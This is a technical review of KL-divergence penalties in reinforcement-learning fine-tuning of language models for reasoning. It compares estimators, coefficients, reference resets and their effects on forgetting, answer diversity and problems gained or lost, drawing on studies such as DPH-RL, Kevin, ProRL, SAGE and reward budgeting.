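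With forward KL, the only way to reduce this penalty is to make the stored answers more probable, so the model rehearses what it could already do. But Chen and colleagues found severe forgetting when a model learned only from its own earlier correct answers. DPH-RL, by contrast, combines stored answers with reinforcement learning on other prompts.

The Jensen-Shannon version compares both policies with their average, so the divergence is always finite. In the report's opening two-answer example, dropping answer B makes the forward KL infinite but the Jensen-Shannon divergence only about 0.04 nats. Yet the two versions performed about equally well. This suggests that rehearsing good answers matters at least as much as a very large penalty for losing rare ones. The comparison with reverse KL therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the KL's direction.

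In one run, too much rehearsal lowered single-attempt accuracy. Li and colleagues applied both the reward and the Jensen-Shannon term to all 8,958 prompts. Pass@16 rose to 76.6 on Bird, above the original model's 75.0, and to 90.3 on Spider, but single-attempt accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4, lower than GRPO's. For a prompt that the original model solved only once in eight attempts, the stored answer may not represent how it usually solves such problems. The model could also score well by copying that answer without learning much else.

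A much smaller set of mastered prompts worked better. Including only the 692 prompts that the original model answered correctly all eight times gave a single-attempt accuracy of 61.4 on Bird and a pass@16 of 87.2 on Spider. Fewer than 8% of the prompts therefore provided considerable protection.

The case against reverse KL is weaker when the training task is mathematics itself. Llama's average pass@k fell from 55.06 in the original model to 49.64 with reverse KL, 51.80 without a penalty and 54.44 with forward KL. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has had more mathematical training, reverse KL scored slightly higher than GRPO without a penalty (68.01 against 67.71), and forward KL scored 70.39. Reverse KL therefore doesn't always preserve less than having no penalty, even in the experiments with the strongest evidence against it.

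Chen and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about direction. They simulated an old skill and a new skill as two separate bell curves, and gave the policy two adjustable curves of its own. When the policy had learned the new skill to the same level in both cases, forward KL had reduced its overlap with the old skill by 0.12, while reverse KL had left that overlap largely intact. (With only one adjustable curve, forward KL did slightly better, losing 0.64 compared with 0.70.)

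The two papers measure the divergence from different distributions. In the simulation, forward KL pulls the policy towards the new skill, as supervised fine-tuning on someone else's answers does, while in DPH-RL it pulls the policy back towards the original model. Forward KL can therefore cause forgetting or prevent it, depending on whether the answers it averages over demonstrate the new skill or come from the original model.

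### Which drift to limit

For average accuracy on an old task, the choice of prompts matters more than the direction of the KL. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance, which is symmetric, using the KL in either direction. A low forward or reverse KL on old prompts therefore guarantees that average accuracy changed little. Neither provides that guarantee if developers calculate it only on new prompts.

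The direction of the KL matters more for things the original model did occasionally, because losing them may increase the reverse KL only slightly. With rewards between 0 and 1, dropping an answer that the original model gives 10% of the time changes the average reward by at most 0.1. But a user who samples twenty answers would probably have seen it from the original model and will never see it from the new one. A forward KL calculated on the original model's answers penalises this loss heavily, but the formula for its best policy showed that it doesn't guarantee varied answers if the rewards favour one of them.

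The most dependable way to keep an old behaviour is therefore to collect prompts that call for it, store the original model's good answers, and penalise the trained policy for making those answers less likely. Developers can't do this for everything a large model knows. Rehearsal on the new task may help preserve some of the rest. In the SQL experiment, it preserved average performance in mathematics, although none of the stored answers involved mathematics. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one training domain.

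## Training runs with the penalty, without it, and with a moving reference

Developers who train a model to reason tend to judge a recipe by whether the reward keeps rising and the text stays coherent, and they check what the model has forgotten only later, if at all. Several of them decided in 2025, based on reward and coherence, that they didn't need the KL penalty.

### Why some reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

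DAPO, the GRPO variant with looser clipping, is the best-known recipe without the penalty. *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's July 2025 technical report, summarises the argument for omitting it, which DAPO shares with three other recipes (VAPO, DeepCoder and Skywork's). The argument is that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning naturally moves far from its starting point, so the penalty works against a change the developer wants.

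This movement may not all be useful. *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO leaves most next-token probabilities almost unchanged, so a large total divergence can come from a minority of tokens. Some of those changes improve the reasoning and others may be accidental, but the penalty discourages both.

The same coefficient also produces a larger penalty on longer answers when the penalty is summed over the whole answer. Suppose the policy drifts by an average of 0.01 nats per token. Over a 200-token reply, the divergence is 2 nats, and at β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.08. Over an 8,000-token chain of reasoning, the divergence is 80 nats and the penalty is 3.2, more than three times the usual reward for a correct answer. The original form of GRPO avoids this by averaging both the reward term and the penalty over the tokens of each answer.

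Developers who keep the penalty often make it much smaller than *DeepSeekMath* did. DeepScaleR, a recipe for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, used 0.001, and NVIDIA used a tenth of that:

| β | Recipe | Divergence at which the penalty cancels a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | *DeepSeekMath* | 25 nats |
| 0.001 | DeepScaleR | 1,000 nats |
| 0.0001 | *Scaling Up RL* | 10,000 nats |
| 0 | DAPO, DeepCoder | No limit |

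### What happened when developers removed it

The clearest case against the penalty comes from a model that writes GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train QwQ-32B, an open model already trained extensively in reasoning. The model made four attempts at each task, and before each new attempt it saw how its earlier kernels had performed. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, so a kernel that ran twice as fast scored 2.3. Each attempt's reward also included a discounted share of later attempts' scores.

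Baronio and colleagues tried a KL penalty because long training runs eventually produced repetitive nonsense. The reward levelled off with β at 0.001 but kept rising with β at 0. QwQ-32B had always begun its reasoning with "Okay," but after about 40 steps it began to use odd variants such as "Okay Amigos". The share of these openings started to climb about 15 steps before the nonsense appeared, so it was a useful warning sign.

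Penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 slowed learning without making the model more stable. Baronio and colleagues delayed the nonsense until step 100 by capping the overall size of each gradient at a low value and dividing each answer's loss by a constant instead of by its own length. Dividing by length discourages each token of a long, bad answer less than each token of a short one. The problem may therefore have come more from how the model was updating than from its distance from the original. However, the researchers compared runs with and without the penalty on reward during training, not on performance on new tasks, and limited computing power kept them from running more extensive tests.

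The penalty mattered much less in *NebulaExp-8B* (ZTE NebulaL0 Post-Training Team, 2026). The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 mathematics, programming and instruction-following problems, sampling five answers per problem. The model averaged 60.24 over 11 benchmarks with the penalty and 60.07 without it. Sampling ten answers per problem instead of five raised the average to 61.11, a change about five times as large.

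Scores on individual benchmarks differed more, but in both directions. The model trained with the penalty scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (53.5, compared with 50.0 without it), and lower on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition (41.9, compared with 44.4). GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gap there is seven answers.

The ZTE team concluded that the penalty wasn't critical but kept it for the stability of larger runs. Its test may not have been very sensitive. The supervised model used for the team's final reinforcement-learning run already averaged 60.99, higher than either version in the comparison. If the test started from the same model, reinforcement learning had not improved the average, so there were few gains that removing the penalty could affect.

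Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, reports a much larger effect in the penalty's favour. He trained small networks from scratch to reverse a sequence of tokens, each of which had two possible values. The network earned a reward only if the whole sequence was correct. These are the error rates for GRPO with eight attempts per problem:

| Sequence length | With the penalty | Without it |
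|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | Over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | Over 95% |

Rewards are very rare in this task. A network that guesses at random gets a sequence of length 7 right about once in 128 attempts, so only about 6% of groups of eight contain a success. At length 10, fewer than 1% do. Kaddour's GRPO made several passes over each batch of answers, so without the penalty, a few lucky successes could change the network a lot.

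But the penalty in this experiment had no fixed reference. The networks had no pretrained version to preserve, so Kaddour measured divergence from the policy that had just produced the batch, which makes the penalty a trust region in this report's terms. The penalty is zero on the first pass over the batch, when the two policies are identical, and limits movement only on later passes.

In a further test, Kaddour removed the groups in which every answer earned the same reward, which also removed the penalty on those groups. With sequences of length 8 and 32 attempts per problem, the error rate rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. These groups gave no information about which answers were better, but the penalty on them had still helped to keep the network stable on later passes. This is good evidence for limiting how far the policy moves on one batch, but it doesn't support keeping the policy near a pretrained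 model.

### Equal coefficients, unequal penalties

Two runs with the same β and the same reference may still apply different penalties, because developers estimate the divergence in different ways and put the estimates in different places. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the main combinations.

For a sampled token, let r = π_ref / π, the token's probability under the reference divided by its current probability. Two common estimates of the divergence are

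K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 is the difference in log-probabilities. K3 adds r − 1, where r = π_ref/π. This term averages zero over samples from π, because the average of r is the sum of the reference's probabilities, which is 1. Both estimates therefore average to the reverse KL. Developers often prefer K3 because it varies less from sample to sample.

The software can subtract the KL estimate from the reward or, as in GRPO, add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A change in the weights changes both the estimate for a given token and how often that token is sampled, and the correct gradient generally has to account for both effects. When the estimate is part of the reward, the software treats it as a fixed score for the sampled token, so the gradient accounts only for the change in sampling frequency. When it is part of the loss, the software differentiates the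 estimate but leaves out the change in sampling frequency.

Consider one token whose probability has risen from 0.01 under the reference to 0.5, and another whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01. Each time the policy samples one of these tokens, the penalty pushes its log-probability up or down. The table gives the size of that push in multiples of β, ignoring the effect of other tokens and of any baseline subtracted from the reward. The last column gives the results that Shah and colleagues saw in training:

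| Estimate and placement | Token that became common | Token that became rare | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Down 3.9 | Up 3.9 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Down 1 | Down 1 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Down 2.9 | Down 45 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | Down 0.98 | Up 49 | Stable |

K1 in the reward is the only one of the four that gives the correct gradient for the whole-answer penalty. K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average. The reference's probability is a constant, so it disappears when the software differentiates the loss, and every sampled token gets the same push. These pushes cancel out on average because probabilities add up to 1, but they still add noise. Even with β set to 1, the result is at best the same as with no penalty.

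Putting K3 in the reward makes matters worse. K3 is never negative, so a token that has become rare receives a large penalty whenever the policy samples it, and becomes rarer still. Performance collapsed partly or completely in every run that Shah and colleagues tried, with β between 0.05 and 1.

K3 in the loss does pull both tokens back, but not as reverse KL would. The rare token gets a push of 49β in the 1% of samples where it appears, and the common token gets 0.98β in half of samples, so both average 0.49β. In general, the average pull on a token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) is β times the change in its probability. This is the token-by-token forward KL that Zhang and Ba described, and its average pull can never exceed β. If training raised a token's probability from one in a million to 0.5, K1 in the reward would push it down by 13β each time it was sampled,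 while K3 in the loss would push it down by only about β.

This may help explain why the penalty didn't stabilise the kernel-writing model. If Baronio and colleagues used GRPO's usual estimate, a fall in the probability of "Okay," from nearly 1 to 0.5 would produce an average pull of only 0.0005 at β = 0.001. Typical pushes from the reward are around a thousand times larger. But a pull this weak makes it harder to explain why the penalty slowed learning so much, so the experiment needs repeating.

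Shah and colleagues also compared the two stable versions by training models on competition mathematics for 250 steps. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 6% higher on mathematics with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and about 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. These are relative improvements, not percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were about 16% in mathematics and about 4% in the sciences.

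These comparisons used the same β for both versions, although that doesn't make the penalties equally strong. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the strength of the penalty rather than the accuracy of the gradient. Comparing models that had drifted equally far from the reference would separate these two effects. The comparisons also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which may be why the result differs from Zhang and Ba's finding that token-by-token penalties suit long chains of reasoning.

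With both stable versions, smaller coefficients led to higher scores. However, the smallest coefficient tested was 0.05, which is 50 times DeepScaleR's and 500 times NVIDIA's. The trend therefore supports reducing a large penalty but doesn't show whether a very small one is better than none.

Another complication is that the policy can change between producing an answer and learning from it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (ICLR 2026) derives a correction for the token-by-token penalty. Shah and colleagues explain that each token's estimate should be multiplied by the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. If a token's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.4, its estimate should count double. GRPO omits this weight from its penalty, so two GRPO runs with the same β can differ because one reuses its samples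 for longer.

The penalty seems more useful when samples are old. Large training systems often let some machines generate answers while others update the model, so the answers come from outdated versions of the policy. Shah and colleagues tested this at three levels of delay with Qwen3-4B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about reaching a target number. With β = 0.005, both stable versions of the penalty kept training steady where training without a penalty became unstable. They saw the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

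### NVIDIA's prolonged training run

*Scaling Up RL* makes the most detailed case for keeping a small penalty in reasoning models. NVIDIA's researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from a larger model's examples. They used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The model usually produced 16 answers to each prompt, and the software discarded prompts the model always or never got right. The KL coefficient was 0.0001.

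The researchers compared four ways of training to see which prevented entropy collapse:

- GRPO without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus
- GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.0001
- DAPO's looser upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster
- an entropy bonus that switches on and off to maintain a target level

Without any of these measures, entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low. All three reduced the fall to some extent. The adjustable bonus was the most flexible but needed careful tuning, so the final recipe combined the KL penalty with DAPO's clipping.

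For this comparison, the report gives training curves but no table of final scores for the four settings. Higher entropy doesn't guarantee better learning. In the same report, a stricter lower clipping limit, which restrains how quickly the policy abandons bad answers, raised entropy but led to worse results. The entropy comparison therefore supports the claim that a small penalty can slow the loss of variety, but not that this variety made the final model better.

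NVIDIA's researchers argue that removing the penalty often makes sense for base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning. A base model may have to change a lot before it can write a long, coherent chain of reasoning. Their own starting model could already do this, so they had reason to use it as a reference and keep the trained model close to it.

This is plausible, but other runs don't follow the pattern. QwQ-32B had even more training in reasoning before it learned to write kernels, yet its reward rose further without the penalty. The ZTE team also started from a fine-tuned model and found almost no difference between training with and without the penalty. How well the reference performs the new task may matter more than whether it is a base model. QwQ-32B reasoned well in general, but it produced a correct kernel for only 56% of the tasks, even with 16 series of eight attempts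 at each.

### When the reference is out of date

NVIDIA's researchers found that even at β = 0.0001, the KL term could come to dominate the loss during training, progressively shrinking the policy updates. This is surprising on the usual scale, because an 8,000-token answer with an average drift of 0.1 nats per token would have a total divergence of 800 nats and a penalty of only 0.08.

One possible explanation is the estimator. NVIDIA used K3 in the loss, which gives a small push on average but can give an enormous one on a single sample. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to one in a million, r is 500,000. When the policy samples that token, the push is about 50 at β = 0.0001, while a typical push from the reward is around 1. The further the policy moves from a fixed reference, the more extreme these pushes can become. The researchers saw sudden spikes in KL, which would fit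 this explanation, but they didn't test it.

The penalty's pull towards the reference can also add up, even when it is weak, because it keeps the same direction. GRPO's rewards are relative to the group average, so when correct and incorrect answers share a token, their pushes on that token largely cancel, but the penalty's pull doesn't.

The researchers' solution was to replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy. This makes r equal to 1 for every token, so the penalty and its pull both start again from zero. They did this when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. The full training had eight runs:

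| Run | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Four types of problem, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens |
| 2 | Reset, otherwise the same setup |
| 3 | Added instruction-following problems |
| 4 and 5 | Added a penalty for answers that didn't end properly |
| 6 and 7 | Increased samples per prompt from 16 to 32, with two resets |
| 8 | Raised the limit to about 16,000 tokens and returned to 16 samples |

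The change from Run 1 to Run 2 is the best evidence for resets, because the data, rewards and other settings stayed the same. When the researchers extended Run 1 without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After the reset, validation scores continued to improve.

But each reset also restarted the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates. NVIDIA used AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and their squares. After unstable training, these averages can distort later updates, so clearing them could help even if the reference stayed the same. To find out which change mattered, NVIDIA would have needed one run that reset only the reference and another that reset only the optimiser.

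The later runs are harder still to interpret because they also changed the data, the reward, the number of samples or the length limit. The final model improved by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but these gains come from the whole training recipe. Part of the gain on puzzles came from putting answers in the right format. The original model often did badly even on easy arithmetic because it got the format wrong.

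According to Shah and colleagues, *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson and others, 2025) reports that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between training with a KL penalty and training without one. This supports the idea that some of the performance loss under the penalty comes from the age of the reference.

### References that move more often

NVIDIA reset its reference when training ran into trouble. The developers of *DeepSeek-R1* did so periodically, as part of the recipe. A third option is to move the reference a little after every update. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba use an exponential moving average of the policy's weights:

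new reference weights = m · old reference weights + (1 − m) · current policy weights

The number m, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the reference moves. If m is 0.99, the original model's share of the reference falls to 37% after 100 updates and to less than 1% after 500. If the policy's weights move steadily in one direction, the reference follows about 100 updates behind. The penalty then depends mainly on how fast the policy is changing, and much less on how far it has moved since training began. Moving the reference gradually avoids the sudden jump of a reset, but the original model's influence on the penalty fades without anyone deciding when it should.

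Kaddour's own method goes further and uses the policy that has just produced the answers. Target Policy Optimization (TPO) gives each sampled answer a target probability proportional to

(probability when sampled) × exp(standardised score)

and trains the policy to match these targets. This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with the latest policy as the reference and a coefficient of 1. If one of eight equally likely answers is correct, its target is about 75% of the group's total probability. On reversed sequences of length 10, TPO had an error rate of 7.4%. When Kaddour removed the old probabilities from the formula, leaving only the scores, the error rate was above 99%. Even a reference that is one batch old can therefore be essential to learning.

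Staying close to recent policies isn't always enough, though. In tests of DyJR, a method that replays answers from recent policies, a reverse KL penalty towards those policies scored 29.4, slightly below plain GRPO's 29.8, while the full method scored 34.1. The reverse KL penalty alone can't explain that gain. The replayed answers may have contributed, since they can train the policy on solutions it has stopped producing.

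### What a moving reference still preserves

The formula for the best policy shows what resets would do under ideal conditions. Suppose training reaches the best policy, the developer makes that policy the new reference, and training starts again with the same β and the same rewards. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(R(y)/β). After n stages, the result is

π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( n · R(y)/β )

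where π_ref is still the original model. This is exactly the best policy for a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/n. Ten stages at β = 0.04 would end in the same place as one stage at β = 0.004.

In the earlier mathematics example, the reference used a familiar correct method 99 times as often as a new one. At β = 0.1, the new method's share of correct answers would change as follows:

| | Both methods earn 1 | New method earns 1.2 |
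|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 1% |
| After one stage | 1% | 7% |
| After two stages | 1% | 36% |
| After three stages | 1% | 80% |

Resets therefore help a better method to overtake the familiar one, but they don't help a rare method that is only equally good. On paper, they preserve the original odds between equally rewarded answers just as well as a fixed reference does. (The calculation is exact for a whole-answer reverse KL penalty. GRPO's version gives different figures for the unequal rewards.)

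Real training doesn't reach the best policy before each reset of the reference, so mistakes can accumulate. In the model of learning that Sinha and colleagues studied, reward alone could widen the odds against the rare method to about 2,900 to 1. With a fixed reference, the penalty would still favour a return to 99 to 1. If the developer reset the reference after the odds had widened, the penalty would favour staying at 2,900 to 1 and would no longer help the rare method recover.

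A series of small moves can also end far from the original. In the earlier example of Pinsker's inequality, a whole-answer KL of 0.02 nats allowed a change of at most 10 percentage points. If each of ten stages had that KL from its own reference, the combined limit would be 100 points, which rules nothing out. The policy may have moved much less, but the penalty towards the latest reference doesn't ensure it.

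NVIDIA's results don't show how much of the original model's behaviour was preserved, because the final tests covered the same broad types of problem as the training. The results in *RL Forgets!* indicate that a fixed reference would not necessarily have protected other skills either.

A developer can use a different reference for each purpose. A recent copy of the policy could keep updates steady on the new task, while stored answers from the original model, as in DPH-RL, could preserve particular older skills.

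## Whether trained models find solutions the original model lacked

Critics of the penalty also say that training only makes a model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve. To test this, researchers have to distinguish solutions the original model lacked from solutions it could produce but rarely did.

### Counting gained and lost problems

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) compares the original and trained models on the same problems, with the same number of attempts at each. A model solves a problem if at least one attempt passes the check. A problem that only the trained model solves is a gain, and one that only the original solves is a loss. The keep and exploration rates in the SQL experiment came from a similar count. Pass@k alone can hide gains and losses when they offset each other. On 50 typo-correction tasks, one model solved 12 before training and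 12 after, but only 10 were the same.

A trained model's gain on a problem doesn't prove that the original model could never solve it. If the original model fails all 8,192 attempts, we can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about one in 2,700. With only 256 attempts, all failures, the limit is about one in 86.

Chance also affects the counts. If both models solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, there is a 47% chance that exactly one of them will solve it when each gets 8,192 attempts. The problem would then count as a gain or a loss although both models were equally likely to solve it. But this noise produces gains and losses equally often, so it can't explain a consistent excess of losses.

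Lucky guesses might explain some of the excess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would almost certainly find the right one in 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking only the final answer can accept faulty reasoning. A trained model whose answers are less varied makes fewer lucky guesses, so some of the problems it seems to have lost may be ones the original never really solved.

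### Gains and losses in eight trained models

Wu and colleagues compared eight trained models with the original models they were trained from. Two of the eight are versions of ProRL, which NVIDIA trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B using GRPO with a KL penalty, looser clipping and reference resets.

| Trained model | KL penalty | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
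| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | Yes | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | Yes | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | Not stated | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | No | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | Not stated | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | Not stated | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | Not stated | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| OVR-7B (images and text) | Not stated | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

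On mathematics, the models made 8,192 attempts at each problem, except for the 14-billion-parameter models (4,096) and OLMo (256). On other tasks they made 1,024 or 2,048. For every model, the problems that only the original version solved outnumbered those that only the trained version solved, although the trained version still solved most of the problems the original had.

The KL penalty can't fully explain why models lose more problems than they gain, because this also happens without it. *Scaling Up RL* lists Skywork's recipe among those with no penalty, and Skywork-OR1-7B lost 3.3 problems for each one it gained. The ratio was 3.6 for the second version of ProRL, which had the penalty. These similar ratios don't show that the penalty has no effect, because the models also differ in size, data and other settings.

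Some losses look more like forgetting than a failure to explore. Of the 163 problems that the first version of ProRL lost, 26 came from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. ProRL's training covered mathematics, programming and reasoning puzzles, which give little practice in recalling facts.

Wu and colleagues also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through training with DAPO, whose published recipe has no KL penalty. They counted which olympiad problems the model could solve within 256 attempts. After 30 training steps, it solved 13 problems that the original model had not, but failed 22 that the original had solved. After 300 steps, those counts were 5 and 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%.

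The source of the training answers may also matter. Wu and colleagues compared DAPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On two sets of difficult mathematics and science problems, the supervised model gained 77 problems and lost 43, while the DAPO model gained 37 and lost 95. The supervised model didn't have to find a solution before learning from it. However, when each model had a single attempt, DAPO did better on one of the sets, at 40.8% compared with 36.0%.

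### More varied tokens, more similar answers

A model can become less certain about its next token while its final answers become more alike. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per problem on five mathematics tests and measured both kinds of entropy, in nats:

| Trained model | Accuracy | Entropy per token | Entropy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
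| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |

Final answers became less varied in every case, but token entropy rose in two models and fell in two. A model might vary its wording or method and still reach the same number. When that number is correct, the loss of variety in final answers is an improvement. Token entropy is therefore a poor measure of discovery, which weakens the case for judging a penalty by how well it prevents entropy collapse.

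### SAGE and the altered reference

*SAGE* argues most directly against the ordinary penalty. It claims that reverse KL keeps the trained policy from reaching rare but correct reasoning, because an answer's probability grows only in proportion to its probability under the reference model. It cites a theorem, which it attributes to Wu and colleagues, that the trained policy can give a correct answer with noticeable probability only if the reference model already did.

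The revised version of *The Invisible Leash* proves almost the reverse for the best policy under the penalty. Suppose the reference solves a problem with probability c, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The best policy then solves it with probability

c · e^(1/β) / ( 1 − c + c · e^(1/β) )

This success rate is never less than c and can be far greater. At β = 0.1, a problem that the reference solves once in 100,000 attempts would have a success rate of 18%. Perfect training under the penalty would therefore make many apparently unsolved problems solvable, and would make none harder. The theorem in *SAGE* also assumes a limited number of samples during training, which explains better than the penalty does why trained models still fail to find rare answers.

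To make rare methods more common, the method multiplies the reference by a guide function, q. The best policy becomes

π*(y) ∝ q(y) · π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

In the earlier example, where the familiar method was 99 times as common as the new one, a q of 99 for the new method and 1 for the familiar one would make them equally likely. The best-performing version of the method calculates q from the policy's entropy at each token. A token contributes a factor of

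1 + 0.3 × (entropy − 1.2)

if the entropy exceeds 1.2, and 1 otherwise. The software multiplies these factors over the whole answer. At an entropy of 2.2 the factor is 1.3, so the new method would need about 18 more such tokens than the familiar one to offset the 99-to-1 odds.

However, entropy is calculated at each position before the model picks a token. If two methods diverge at one token, both get the same factor there, even if one is much rarer. The guide favours answers that pass through many uncertain positions, which may or may not use a rare method. The toy example in *SAGE* gives the common and rare answers entropies of 0.1 and 5.0 at their first token, but both start from the same prompt, so they must have the same entropy there.

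The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with β at 0.05 and tested it on 234 competition problems. These are averages over three test sets:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO with forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO with the altered reference | 28.4% | 72.9% |

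Altering the reference raised pass@256 by 1.5 points over ordinary GRPO, or about four more problems. But in the comparison that isolates the penalty, the model trained with reverse KL solved two or three more problems at 256 attempts than the one trained without a penalty, which goes against the paper's claim. The difference is too small to show that the penalty helps discovery, but there is no sign that the penalty reduced it.

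The tests with other algorithms are harder to interpret. The DAPO baseline had no KL penalty, so applying the method added both a penalty and an altered reference. Pass@256 rose from 69.6% to 71.2%, about the same as GRPO with the ordinary penalty. In a model that had already learned long reasoning, pass@64 was 77.8% before training, 77.1% after GRPO and 77.4% with the altered reference.

The method made proof by contradiction, a rare form of reasoning in the starting model, more common on AIME problems. It appeared in 3.3% of correct solutions, compared with 0.8% under GRPO and 0.7% in the starting model. The count relied on keywords, and the starting model already used the technique, so this is better evidence that training revived a rare technique than that it created a new one.

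### Strategy collapse

*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of alternatives to reward maximisation, which it argues draws the policy towards the highest-reward answers. It also argues that a KL penalty towards the reference model doesn't stop the policy from settling on one of them. When those answers have equal rewards, imperfect learning must be part of the cause, because the best policy under the penalty keeps the reference model's relative odds between them.

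*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* reports a more severe failure, in which accuracy suddenly drops after a long period of improvement. This happened with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and adding a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty to GRPO did not prevent it. The researchers define a strategy as a group of answers that training tends to reinforce together. They argue that training concentrates the policy on one strategy per problem until too few strategies remain to support its accuracy.

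The first half of this argument resembles the drift that Sinha and colleagues derived for average reward. The second half is weaker. The theorem gives the minimum number of strategies only up to an unspecified constant, so it doesn't show that one strategy per problem is too few. A model that always used one reliable method could still answer every problem correctly. On GPQA's multiple-choice questions, the researchers saw signs of concentration without the sudden fall in accuracy.

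In Mesh Learning, their proposed remedy, a larger model first writes short descriptions of four possible strategies for each problem, and the policy attempts the problem with each one before training. During training, a balancing term discourages any strategy's correct answers from gaining probability faster than the others', relative to the original model. If the correct answers from every strategy gain probability by the same factor, the odds between strategies stay as they were in the original model. The balancing term is meant to preserve these odds at every step, whereas the KL penalty guarantees them only for the optimal policy.

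For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over four attempts was:

| Training | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.3% | 40.0% | 82.2% |
| GRPO with method descriptions only | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% |

The KL penalty made almost no difference, and neither did the descriptions alone. The balancing term seems to have been essential, although the researchers didn't test it without the descriptions. These scores measure how reliably the model solves problems, so they don't show how many of the newly solved problems were beyond the original model's ability.

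### Sharing the reward among correct answers

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how strongly training separates correct answers from wrong ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers is about 3.0 whether one or seven of eight answers are correct. Training therefore still separates them strongly on problems the model has nearly mastered.

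Reward budgeting gives each problem a total reward of 1 and divides it equally among the correct answers. A single correct answer in a group of eight receives 1, but seven correct answers receive 1/7 each. For independent samples from the current policy, and before clipping, Jia and colleagues prove that this maximises an objective equal to

pass@1 + pass@2 / 2 + pass@3 / 3 + … + pass@7 / 7

averaged over the training problems. This rewards the model for having some chance of solving many problems. A small improvement in the success rate on a problem the model solves 1% of the time counts about six times as much as the same improvement on one it solves 90% of the time.

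They tested the change with and without a KL penalty. Average scores for Qwen3-8B on five mathematics and physics tests were:

| | Ordinary GRPO | Reward budgeting |
|---|---|---|
| With KL penalty | 59.87% | 66.53% |
| Without KL penalty | 60.27% | 65.65% |

Reward budgeting raised the average by 5 to 7 points, while removing the penalty changed it by less than 1 point in either direction. The individual results are less precise than the averages suggest. Every AIME score is a whole number of problems out of 30, so scores differ in steps of 3.3 points. This is surprising for an average over eight responses.

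The gains from reward budgeting didn't depend on keeping entropy high, since entropy was generally lower with it than without it. In a separate test, an entropy bonus during the first 500 steps raised entropy but didn't lastingly improve accuracy. Reward budgeting also raised the average pass@8 of Llama-3.2-3B from 19.75% to 23.86%, but Jia and colleagues don't count how many problems the model became able to solve or stopped being able to solve.

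### Tasks on which ProRL surpassed the original model

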